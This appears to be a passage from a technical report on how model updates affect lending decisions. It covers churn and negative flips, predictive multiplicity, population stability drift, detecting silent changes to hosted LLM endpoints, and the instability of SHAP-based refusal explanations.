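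| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 700 |

The new version corrects 300 errors and makes 300 new ones, so accuracy stays the same, but 600 outputs change, which is a churn of 6%. The new errors are negative flips, because the old version got those cases right.

Published rates of negative flips use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all cases, which gives 3% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old version got right, which gives 3.3%. The first rate can never exceed the new version's error rate, so it looks low for any accurate model. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also reports the share of the new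 version's errors that are negative flips, which is 30% in the example.

The lender can measure churn as soon as both versions have scored the same applications. To count negative flips, it must also know whether each borrower repaid, so it has to use old loans, and that sample excludes all the applicants it refused.

Sheng and Lu studied five updates of small open-weight language models. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy on 3,000 hard multiple-choice questions by 2.1 percentage points. Yet the new model got 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong. On school mathematics problems, the same update reversed only 2.6% of the correct answers. Luck probably explains part of the difference. The models had to pick an option without reasoning first, and the old one was right on only about 42% of the hard questions, so some of its correct answers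 must have been guesses.

Checking only borderline cases would miss many negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that they can also affect confident predictions, and Sheng and Lu found that the old model's confidence predicted them poorly in programming tasks. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The results were mixed because this also brought back the old model's own errors. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in a third.

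### When many models are equally good

Churn compares two particular models, but the lender could have trained many others with nearly the same accuracy. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of this multiplicity. Both consider all models of a given type whose error rate is at most ε above the deployed model's. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed one. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with it.

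Suppose the lender trains 50 alternative models whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the deployed model's. The alternative that differs most from the deployed model gives a different decision on 310 of 10,000 applications. Discrepancy is therefore 3.1%, the largest share of decisions that could change if the lender switched to any one of these models. Ambiguity is 9%, because 900 applications get a different decision from at least one of the 50 alternatives and so depend on which model the lender chose.

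Accuracy limits discrepancy. Two yes-or-no models can disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree on more cases than their errors add up to. If R is the deployed model's error rate,

discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε

If a lender's model has a 5% error rate and the tolerance is one point, the limit is 11%. Models that predict whether a defendant will be rearrested often have error rates of a third, which puts the limit above 60%, too high to constrain much.

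Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on eight US datasets about reoffending and failure to appear in court, using an exhaustive search for the linear models that disagreed most. With a tolerance of one point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On one rearrest dataset, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. When they instead trained 1,100 models in the ordinary way, varying only how strongly training penalised large weights, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. The lender's 50 alternatives can therefore reveal multiplicity, but low figures from them don't rule it out.

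The lender should vary the training data as well as the seed. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports a simulation in which 10,000 models trained on the same sample behaved alike, even for cases where the two classes overlapped. Conflicts became visible when each model was trained on its own sample. The lender also has to define "nearly as good", because *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that both measures vary considerably with the performance metric used to define the set of models.

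Even when worst-case figures are large, ordinary models may conflict less often. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool in use for over 15 years and found that models with similar accuracy agreed on individuals far more than the theoretical minimum, even when their coefficients differed. So the lender has to measure multiplicity on its own data, preferably for each group of applicants. In one dataset that Marx and colleagues used, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians.

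If the deployed model refuses an applicant whom equally accurate models would approve, the lender can't use accuracy to justify choosing refusal over approval. The lender can still describe the deployed model faithfully in the refusal letter, though another model might refuse the same applicant based on different features. But the lender can't honestly tell the applicant that the data required a refusal.

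Singh and Castillo found that giving each person the lowest risk estimated by any of the models was an effective remedy. The cost to the lender depends on how much the models disagree. If a repaid loan earns €1,000 and a default loses €4,000, lending to someone with a true default risk of 21% loses €50 on average, and lending to someone with a true risk of 30% loses €500. The rule also becomes more lenient as the lender adds models, because the lowest of 100 estimates is usually lower than the lowest of ten. It would be safer to decide on the average score and send applicants to a loan officer when the models conflict.

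The lender could separately test whether its officers remove the arbitrariness by randomly assigning which of two equally accurate models' scores an officer sees, then comparing the officers' final decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment that used this kind of random assignment with college admissions reviewers.

### Reducing churn and what it costs

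Some churn corrects errors, so the lender mainly wants to remove the part due to chance. Replacing the current model with one trained with another seed doesn't reduce expected churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) proves that two models from the same random training procedure have the same expected churn against any third model.

If the effects of different seeds are independent, averaging the scores of k models divides the chance variation in each score by √k. With ten models, the lender's 2% churn from seeds alone would fall to roughly 0.6%, provided that applicants are spread fairly evenly around the cut-off. Accuracy rarely suffers, but the lender has to train and run ten models, and an explanation has to cover 8,000 trees instead of 800. Averaging also doesn't remove the churn that comes from new data. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn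 Reduction* (2023) mentions a substitute called ELODI, which needs less computation but is slightly worse than a full set of models on both accuracy and churn.

Another method, distillation, trains the new model to agree with the old one. Let y be 1 if a past borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise, and let p_old be the risk that the old model gave. The new model then learns from the target

λ · p_old + (1 − λ) · y

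where λ sets how strongly the old model pulls. If the old model gave a risk of 30% to someone who repaid, the target with λ = 0.5 is 15% instead of 0. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) shows that this is mathematically equivalent to training under a limit on churn.

Training the new model to match the old one also preserves some of the old model's errors. Suppose the old model is right on 9,500 of 10,000 cases. Ordinary retraining changes 400 decisions, correcting 220 errors and making 180 new ones, for an accuracy of 95.4%. Distillation changes only 200 decisions, correcting 110 errors and making 90 new ones, for an accuracy of 95.2%. Compared with ordinary retraining, distillation gives the lender 90 fewer negative flips but leaves 110 more old errors uncorrected. One variant described in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity* puts more weight on matching the old model in the cases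 it got right, so the new model is freer to correct the rest.

A warm start continues training from the old model instead of starting again. The lender could keep its 800 trees and fit another 100 to the errors those trees make on recent loans. Most scores would move only a little. But the old trees stay unchanged, so the new ones have to offset any outdated patterns in them, which makes correction slow if the economy has changed. If the lender discovers that the 2,000 loans from one broker were faulty, it has to retrain from scratch to remove their influence.

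### Drift in inputs and in outcomes

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If the lender starts advertising to students, more applicants have low incomes, which is data drift. Concept drift occurs if a rise in interest rates makes a once-safe debt ratio risky.

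Banks usually track changes in the inputs with the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides a feature, or the model's score, into bins and compares the share of applicants in each bin at development, qⱼ, with the share now, Pⱼ:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose four income bins each held 25% of applicants at development and now hold 20%, 25%, 25% and 30%.

| Bin | Then | Now | Contribution |
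|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Highest | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| Total | | | 0.020 |

By convention, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) credit these thresholds to Lewis, but consider such rules of thumb hard to justify statistically.

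The usual thresholds ignore sample size. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of applicants, m, approximately follows a chi-square distribution. With four bins, chance alone produces an index above 7.8/m only 5% of the time. For 10,000 applicants this limit is 0.0008, so an index of 0.020 clearly indicates a real change, although it counts as no change under the usual thresholds. For a branch with 100 applicants the limit is 0.078, so an index of 0.020 could easily be due to chance.

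More bins also raise the index. With 200 applicants in 20 equal bins, it would exceed 0.1 more than a third of the time even if the applicant population had not changed. If a bin that used to hold applicants is now empty, the index is infinite. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that gives the right limit for any number of bins. It draws m applicants at random in proportion to the old bin shares, computes the index, repeats this many times and takes the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

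But a change can be real and still too small to matter. In one of their examples with 100,000 applicants, a standard test rejects stability because the share of men has moved from 50% to 50.5%. They suggest also reporting the overlap, which is found by taking the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adding these up. In the income example it is 20 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 95%, which a manager can understand without knowing statistics.

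The formula for the index contains no outcomes, so it can't measure accuracy. If defaults double in every income bin while the mix of applicants stays the same, the index is zero even though the model is badly wrong. A rush of wealthy applicants can push the index above 0.25 without making any individual prediction worse. The distribution can also shift without any change in the applicants. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new credit provider that checks everybody's credit file for a marketing campaign. Everyone then has one more recent enquiry, so a model that counts enquiries rates them as riskier, although their risk is the same.

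To detect concept drift, the lender has to compare predicted with actual defaults. Suppose it approved 7,000 loans in March with an average predicted risk of 6%, so it expects 420 defaults within a year. If 480 borrowers default, the excess is about three standard deviations. This is strong evidence that the model now underestimates risk, though the evidence is weaker if a recession made many borrowers default together. The lender gets this result a year late and only for applicants it approved. Missed payments in the first three months would give an earlier but less reliable warning.

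### Hosted models that change without notice

The provider decides when the assistant's language model changes, and the version name may stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that routing errors in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, while the interface customers used did not change.

The same paper cites an experiment in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and describes this as a change without a new version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment compared explicitly different versions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that updates can break things than that providers update models secretly.

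A fixed test set is the most direct check because it can use the lender's own task. But the 50 files the lender runs every night are too few to reveal a rise in copying errors from 2% to 4%, which would add one error a night on average. Detecting that rise reliably could take about 1,100 files.

Statistical comparison of outputs can detect much smaller changes. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the letter "x" and average these values for each token. They then compute the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they shuffle the samples from both periods many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much. In tests on altered models, the method detected a single step of further training.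 At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a test set of 100 algebra questions.

The study monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, ranging from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. OpenAI's result covers only 6.9 years of monitoring across its endpoints, so it is compatible with a true rate of 0.4 a year. No provider confirmed a change. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two said that it makes changes regularly.

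*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes from output text alone. The method doesn't need log probabilities, which is useful because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, so that the answer varies even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. If both answers are equally likely, three draws agree by chance 25% of the time, so a single prompt would be a poor test. With the five prompts the method uses, the chance that the three draws agree on every prompt is only 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

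Researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight changed persistently. A public changelog explained one of these changes. The provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion.

Neither method identifies what changed or whether it matters. One step of further training may not alter a single payslip reading, so the lender should respond to an alarm by running its larger test set rather than treating the alarm as a failure. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an endpoint every few hours and logs stable periods and changes. With such a log, the lender could tell which applications the assistant had processed since the last full test.

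Audit results can become outdated in the same way. Facchini (*Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026) asked the same dated version of GPT-4.1 to make start-up investments in September 2025 and again a year later, using identical prompts and 5,400 calls each time. The founders differed only in name and university. A degree from an elite university raised the investment by 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 and 0.37 in 2026, and an advantage for French names disappeared. Together, the nine measured effects changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single effect did after adjusting for the small number of founder names and for multiple tests.

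A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable difference, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation. But Facchini can't establish what changed, and the 2025 responses don't record which model the provider actually served.

Of the four models in the 2025 audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. In DeepSeek's newer model, elite founders' advantage in how often they were funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while their advantage in the amount among funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Repeating only the check on amounts would have suggested that the preference for elite founders had shrunk. When a provider announces that it will retire the assistant's model, the lender should therefore run all its tests on the successor while both models are still available, so that it can also count churn and negative flips on the same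 files.

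## When faithful explanations are unstable

Explanation stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same after a small input change or retraining. Retraining can change the reason for a decision without changing the decision. When features are correlated, an explanation may have to be less stable to remain faithful.

### The smallest case

Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants earn less than €30,000 and 2,000 have a debt ratio above 45%. The two features are correlated, so 1,950 applicants are in both groups. Model A uses only income and predicts a 24% risk of default for the low-income group and 4% for everyone else. Model B uses only the debt ratio and predicts 24% for the high-debt group and 4% for everyone else. Both models predict 8% on average. Their predictions differ for only 100 applicants, a churn of 1%, and the models could easily be equally accurate.

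Each model predicts 24% for an applicant in both groups, 16 points above the average. The SHAP values, which divide this gap among the features, differ completely between the models.

| | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 16 |
| Average of the two | 8 | 8 |

A faithful ranking has to put income first for model A and the debt ratio first for model B. If retraining replaces A with B, the main reason given to the applicant changes even though the application, the risk and the decision stay the same.

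Boosted trees rarely ignore a feature completely, but they tend to favour one of a correlated pair. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) traces this to the order of training. If the first tree splits on income, it removes part of the signal that income and the debt ratio share, and the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to split on income again. This advantage adds up over hundreds of trees. In simulated data with groups of five features correlated at 0.9, importance became more concentrated on one feature as a single model grew. This did not happen when the researchers averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of all the methods compared, so the lender can't solve the problem by training a bigger model.

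### The theorem and its proof

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), by the same team, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if, for any two correlated features, training might produce one model that ranks them one way and another that ranks them the other way. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature the larger attribution. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it orders every pair without ties. SHAP values are called complete in a different sense, because they add up to the gap between the model's prediction and the baseline.

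Suppose, for contradiction, that a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts either income or the debt ratio first. If it puts income first, then because it is stable, it also puts income first for model B. But the debt ratio has the larger attribution in model B, so a faithful ranking must put the debt ratio first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts the debt ratio first, the same argument applies with model A.

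The result depends heavily on the theorem's premise. "Stable" is also a strict condition, since a single reversal among a thousand models violates it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that the order will stay the same, but it doesn't establish how often the order will change. To address frequency, Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that if two features are interchangeable in the process that generates the data, and the training procedure treats them alike, each order should come up half the time. One step in the argument, that exact ties almost never occur, has only an informal proof. Income and debt ratio aren't interchangeable in this sense, so one of them may well come first in most of the lender's models.

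The team wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem needs no assumption beyond its premise about opposite orders. The Lean project contains 305 results, and many of the others depend on up to 16 further axioms. Translating these axioms into Lean exposed two contradictions that the team had missed.

One of the results that needs extra axioms predicts how far a boosted model overweights its favoured feature. If the correlation is ρ, the favoured feature's attribution is larger by a factor of

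1 / (1 − ρ²)

The formula assumes a particular pattern of splits and that attributions are proportional to the number of splits. It gives a ratio of 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but the measured ratios of split counts ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. The computer check shows that the formula follows from the axioms, but it doesn't test whether real trees satisfy them. The team's proof that averaging over many models converges on a stable ranking uses all the axioms.

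### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues measured how common this instability is in 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. On each dataset they trained 20 boosted-tree models that differed only in the random seed, and ranked each model's features by the average size of their SHAP values on a fixed set of up to 500 cases. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, with a confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

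The paper's introduction says that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. It counted a dataset as unstable if even one pair of features was unstable, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. The researchers also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because with 20 models a pair whose true rate of disagreement is exactly 10% exceeds the threshold only 32% of the time. But chance can also inflate the share. A pair with a true rate of 5% exceeds the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 30 such pairs would count as unstable about 90% of the time if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why the share is so high for datasets with many features.

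Correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they are also about equally important. In real loans from Lending Club, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and no correlated pair was unstable. In simulated credit data, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped places only 8% of the time. Explanations were much less stable in a simulation with five overlapping income features, such as salary, bonus and overtime, where 43% of 6,602 refused applicants had a different top reason depending on which of 25 models the researchers used.

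The lender could hide the instability by fixing the seed. Without random sampling of rows and columns, the program XGBoost produced the same ranking in all 50 runs on one medical dataset. But when the researchers trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, with a fixed seed and no other randomness, 45 of the 435 pairs were unstable. When only the program's own sampling varied, 67 were unstable. Retraining on the lender's next batch of loans would have a similar effect to changing the rows.

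Changing the definition of an "unknown" feature doesn't reliably help either. Under both versions of SHAP tested, the order of two simulated features flipped about half the time when their effects on the outcome were equal, but never when one effect was three times the other. The difference needed to prevent flips is less clear. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the order flipped 48% of the time in one of the paper's experiments and never in another.

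### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. The lender trains many models independently, averages their attributions and reports a tie between features that the average can't separate. In the smallest case, income and the debt ratio would both get 8 points and share first place.

The number of models needed depends on two quantities. Let Δ be the gap between the two features' attributions, averaged over all the models that training might produce, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the chance that the average of M models puts the features in the wrong order is

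Φ(−Δ√M / σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function and "wrong" means different from the long-run order. This chance falls to 5% when Δ√M / σ reaches 1.645. Solving for M and squaring 1.645 gives

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

Suppose income's attribution is 0.5 points larger than the debt ratio's on average, but the difference varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, four times the average difference.

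| Models averaged | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Φ(−0.25) = 40% |
| 10 | Φ(−0.79) = 21% |
| 25 | Φ(−1.25) = 11% |
| 44 | Φ(−1.66) = 5% |

The 44 is 2.71 × 16 = 43.4, rounded up. If the gap were zero, no number of models would be enough, and a tie would be the only stable answer.

Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six real datasets, the formula's predicted rates were similar to the measured rates when the gap was at least half the noise. For closer pairs, the formula predicted an average rate of 40% but the researchers measured 18%, so 44 models may be more than the lender needs. A harder problem is that the lender doesn't know Δ and σ in advance. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating them from five models, but the standard error of the average gap would then be 2/√5, or about 0.9 points, which is larger than the gap.

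The lender also needs a rule for declaring ties, because two averages are almost never exactly equal. The paper's rule divides the average gap by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. With a gap of 0.5, noise of 2 and 25 models, the typical result is 1.25, so income and the debt ratio would usually tie. A tie means the evidence doesn't show which feature is more important, not that they are equally important, and it may disappear when the lender trains more models.

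Plain averaging over random seeds may be enough to make rankings stable. Caraker and colleagues' own method, DASH, trains 200 models with varied settings and keeps a diverse selection of at most 30. In a simulation with linear effects and features correlated at 0.9, rankings from repeated runs of DASH had an average correlation of about 0.98 with each other. Averaging 30 models that differed only in their seeds also gave about 0.98, and single models gave 0.96. The differences were much larger on a breast-cancer dataset with many near-duplicate measurements, where they found correlations of 0.38 for single models, 0.86 for averaging over seeds and 0.93 for DASH.

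An average can also hide disagreement. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on synthetic data in which two features were exactly symmetrical for the case they explained. Four networks ranked one feature higher. The fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked the other higher, yet the averaged attributions still suggested a clear order. Laberge and colleagues therefore rank one feature above another only if every model that fits well enough agrees. Any order that passes this test also appears in the averaged ranking, so the test is stricter than averaging. Their method covers additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests but not boosted trees. The lender could apply the same unanimity rule to 50 models of its own, though those 50 might not include a good model that disagrees.

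### What the average explains

SHAP values have a useful property called linearity in the model. If h₁ and h₂ are two models and φ gives the SHAP values for one applicant, measured against the same reference group, then

φ( ½h₁ + ½h₂ ) = ½φ(h₁) + ½φ(h₂)

This holds because each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, so the lender gets the same result by averaging the predictions before computing SHAP values or averaging the SHAP values afterwards. The averaged attributions are the exact SHAP values of a model that averages the predictions of A and B. That model predicts 24% for the applicant in the smallest case, with 8 points coming from income and 8 from the debt ratio. The lender has to use the same scale throughout, because averaging attributions for the underlying score explains the average score, not the average risk.

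It also matters whether attributions are averaged with their signs. Suppose recent credit checks add 5 points to an applicant's risk in one model and subtract 5 points in another. The signed average is 0, which is the correct SHAP value for the averaged model. The average of the absolute values is 5, which is wrong for the averaged model even as a magnitude. Of the two papers by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, *First-Mover Bias* averages signed values case by case, while *The Attribution Impossibility* averages each model's mean absolute values. Mean absolute values measure how much the models rely on a feature on average, but they don't explain any one model's predictions.

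Even a correct signed average doesn't explain the model used for the decision, unless the lender deploys the averaged model. If the lender used model A to refuse the applicant, a letter that gives income and the debt ratio equal weight is wrong about the debt ratio, because model A would still predict 24% if the applicant paid off every debt.

### The reasons an applicant is owed

Caraker and colleagues illustrate the harm with a loan refusal letter that may cite income with one seed and the debt ratio with another. They propose a letter that calls the two "jointly the primary risk factors", which they consider stable, honest and compliant. Under model A, this wording would be stable but not honest, because model A doesn't use the debt ratio. It would also be hard to reconcile with the US rule that the reasons must relate to factors actually scored and with the EU Court's requirement to explain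 the procedure and principles actually applied.

On one view, a change in the explanation after retraining isn't a defect. An applicant is owed an explanation of the model used to refuse them, and that model is a fixed file, so the lender can recompute its attributions at any time and get the same answer. If the lender retrains the model and a second refusal letter gives a different main reason, both letters can be true, just as two loan officers can refuse the same person on different grounds. The researchers accept much of this. They write that a single model which uses one of two correlated features has a "legitimate" attribution, and that their theorem describes the set of possible models, not any deployed one. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

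The right explanation depends on whether the claim is about the model or about borrowers. For a refusal letter, a complaint or the investigation of a particular error, the lender should explain the deployed model, even if the next version will give different reasons. One model's ranking is poor evidence for a claim about borrowers, such as "income predicts default better than the debt ratio". The lender should average the ranking over many models before using it to write credit policy, choose which data to collect or publish research. If income drops from first to third place after retraining, the lender should check how much the ranking changes when only the random seed changes before concluding that borrowers have changed.

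A check for discrimination can test whether the deployed model relies on postcode, or whether the lender's training procedure tends to produce models that do. The first question is about one file and has a repeatable answer, though that answer applies only until the lender replaces the model. The second is about many models. Caraker and colleagues call the result of a single-model check a coin flip, which is accurate only for the second question, and only when postcode and a correlated feature are about equally important.

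The lender can bring the two views closer together by deploying an average of several models. The average of the models' signed attributions is then exactly faithful to the deployed model and varies less between retrainings. Features with similar attributions would still sometimes swap ranks. With ten models and noise four times the gap between two features' attributions, their order would be wrong 21% of the time, so a letter with room for both features should name both.

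### Small changes to the input

An explanation can also change when the model stays the same and the application hardly differs. Some methods use random samples, so the lender should first check how much the explanation varies when nothing changes. Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times with a sampling version of SHAP. With 50 reference cases, 11% of feature pairs switched order in more than 10% of the runs. With 200, 4% did. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% did, so in that experiment the choice of model mattered far more than sampling noise.

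A common measure of sensitivity to the input is the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the original application, x′ is any altered application within a chosen distance, φ gives the attributions and ‖·‖ is the size of a difference. Lower values mean a more stable explanation. Suppose reducing an applicant's income from €30,100 to €29,800 raises income's attribution from 4 points to 6 and leaves the other attributions unchanged. The ratio is 2/300, or 0.0067 points per euro. If the lender recorded income in thousands of euros, the ratio would be 6.7 points per thousand euros.

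Relative stability measures avoid this dependence on units by comparing percentage changes. The attribution rose by 50% and the income fell by 1%, so the ratio is 50 in either unit. Testers usually count only altered inputs that leave the decision unchanged, and take the largest ratio they find. They also set a minimum for the denominator so that the ratio can't become infinite. Even so, a rise in a feature's attribution from 0.1 to 0.3 points counts as a 200% change, though no applicant would notice it.

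Both measures suit smooth models better than trees. If the jump in the example occurs at a split point of €30,000, incomes of €30,001 and €29,999 give a Lipschitz ratio of 1 instead of 0.0067, and incomes closer together on either side of the split give a higher one. The worst value the tester reports then depends mainly on how close the samples fall to a split point.

A high value may also be caused by the model. In the example, the predicted risk rises from 16% to 18%. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so the values in a faithful explanation had to change by 2 points in total. One variant of relative stability accounts for this by dividing by the percentage change in the output, here 12.5%, which gives a ratio of 4. The lender can use this ratio to distinguish explanations that change with the prediction from those that change without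 it.

None of these measures can detect an explanation that is stable because it is uninformative. If every letter gives the same attributions to every applicant, the numerator is always zero and the score is perfect. Caraker and colleagues note the same problem for retraining, where a method that assigns every feature an equal share is perfectly stable across models. A stability score is therefore meaningful only alongside a test of faithfulness, such as the share of letters whose suggested change reverses the decision.

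This problem affects how to interpret *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, a large study of text classifiers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the most important word in a text changed after small edits, including typos, deleted or reordered words, synonyms, and translation into German and back. To find that word, they removed each word in turn and chose the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They made 64,800 comparisons, using six models, three datasets, 200 texts from each dataset, and 18 kinds and strengths of edit.

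| Model | Parameters | Top word changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% |

BERT and RoBERTa kept the same label after at least 98% of the edits on every dataset, so their explanations changed far more often than their answers. Zhang and colleagues, at the business-software company Workday, report that auditors objected to such explanations in personnel and compliance work because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag. The type of edit made a large difference. Deleting words changed the top word 83% of the time for the two small models and 20% for the others, while synonyms and back-translation changed it only 2% to 3% of the time for both groups.

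Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the more stable explanations to the newer type of model, because those models were also more than 50 times as large. They also warn that a model can be "stably misleading", and their method could miss this. A very confident model may keep nearly the same confidence whichever word is removed. If all the words tie, the study's rule picks the leftmost one, and it may pick the same word again after the edit. The researchers checked that the results held when the label stayed the same, but this doesn't rule out ties, and they don't report how often ties occurred. A lender considering the 70-billion-parameter model for its stable explanations should first test whether they are faithful, because it would pay about 636 times as much per explanation as with BERT.

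### Advice that an update invalidates

The refusal letter for application A-58213 said that an income of €30,500 would have led to approval. Suppose the applicant finds better-paid work, reaches €30,500 in September and applies again. By then the lender has replaced model 14, and the new version refuses the application. The letter was faithful to model 14 in March, but the applicant has spent six months following advice that no longer works.

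Before releasing a new version, the lender can measure how much of its earlier advice is still valid. It takes recent refusal letters, makes the suggested change in each application and runs the new model on the results. If the new model approves 2,550 of 3,000 altered applications, 85% of the advice is still valid. The lender should report this figure separately from churn, which could be only 3% for the same update because most applicants are far from the cut-off. The altered applications are much closer to it. Each contains the smallest change that would have won approval under the old model, so a slight shift in the model can reverse the decision.

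The size of the safety margin therefore greatly affects whether the suggested change will still work. Suppose the new model's risk estimates for these altered applications differ from the old ones by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 percentage points. If the suggested change brings the old estimate down to 19.9%, the new model will put it above the 20% cut-off with probability Φ(−0.1/0.5), or 42%. If the change brings it down to 19%, the probability is Φ(−1/0.5), or about 2%. With this larger margin, the letter would have to name a higher income, perhaps €32,000 instead of €30,500, and some applicants who could have reached the lower figure might give up. To limit this increase, the lender could test each suggestion on several retrained models and choose the smallest change that leads to approval under nearly all of them.

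Such a margin protects against random variation between versions but not against a real change in risk. If interest rates rise and the new model adds 3 points to everyone's estimate, even advice with a one-point margin fails. The lender could instead promise to honour its letters for six months if the applicant makes the stated change and nothing else in the file gets worse. This would cost the lender little for applicants whose true risk is just above the cut-off, and more for those further above it. A lender that won't accept that cost should at least state the date and limits of the advice in the letter: "With an income of €30,500, we would have approved this application on 12 March. Our criteria may change."

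## Choosing when the criteria compete

Averaging several models reduces churn but gives the lender more models to trace and replay. An additive model makes each decision easier to explain but may get more decisions wrong.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as income or missed payments. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting its results, correcting the data and training again. Its most accurate models were sparse. A lender could find data errors in the same way. For example, if an additive model's curve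 shows risk dropping at a debt ratio of exactly 99%, a script may have written 99 wherever the ratio was missing.

Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one could replace the model. This is a strong objection to explanations that try to copy the whole model, but it doesn't apply to a letter that names one tested change, because the letter can be exactly right about that change.

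The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) accepts that complex models can be more accurate when the true pattern is complex and the data are plentiful and varied. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that additive models perform worse on datasets dominated by high-order interactions, in which a feature's effect depends on several others. For example, a low income might be risky only for applicants who also have high debts and a new job.

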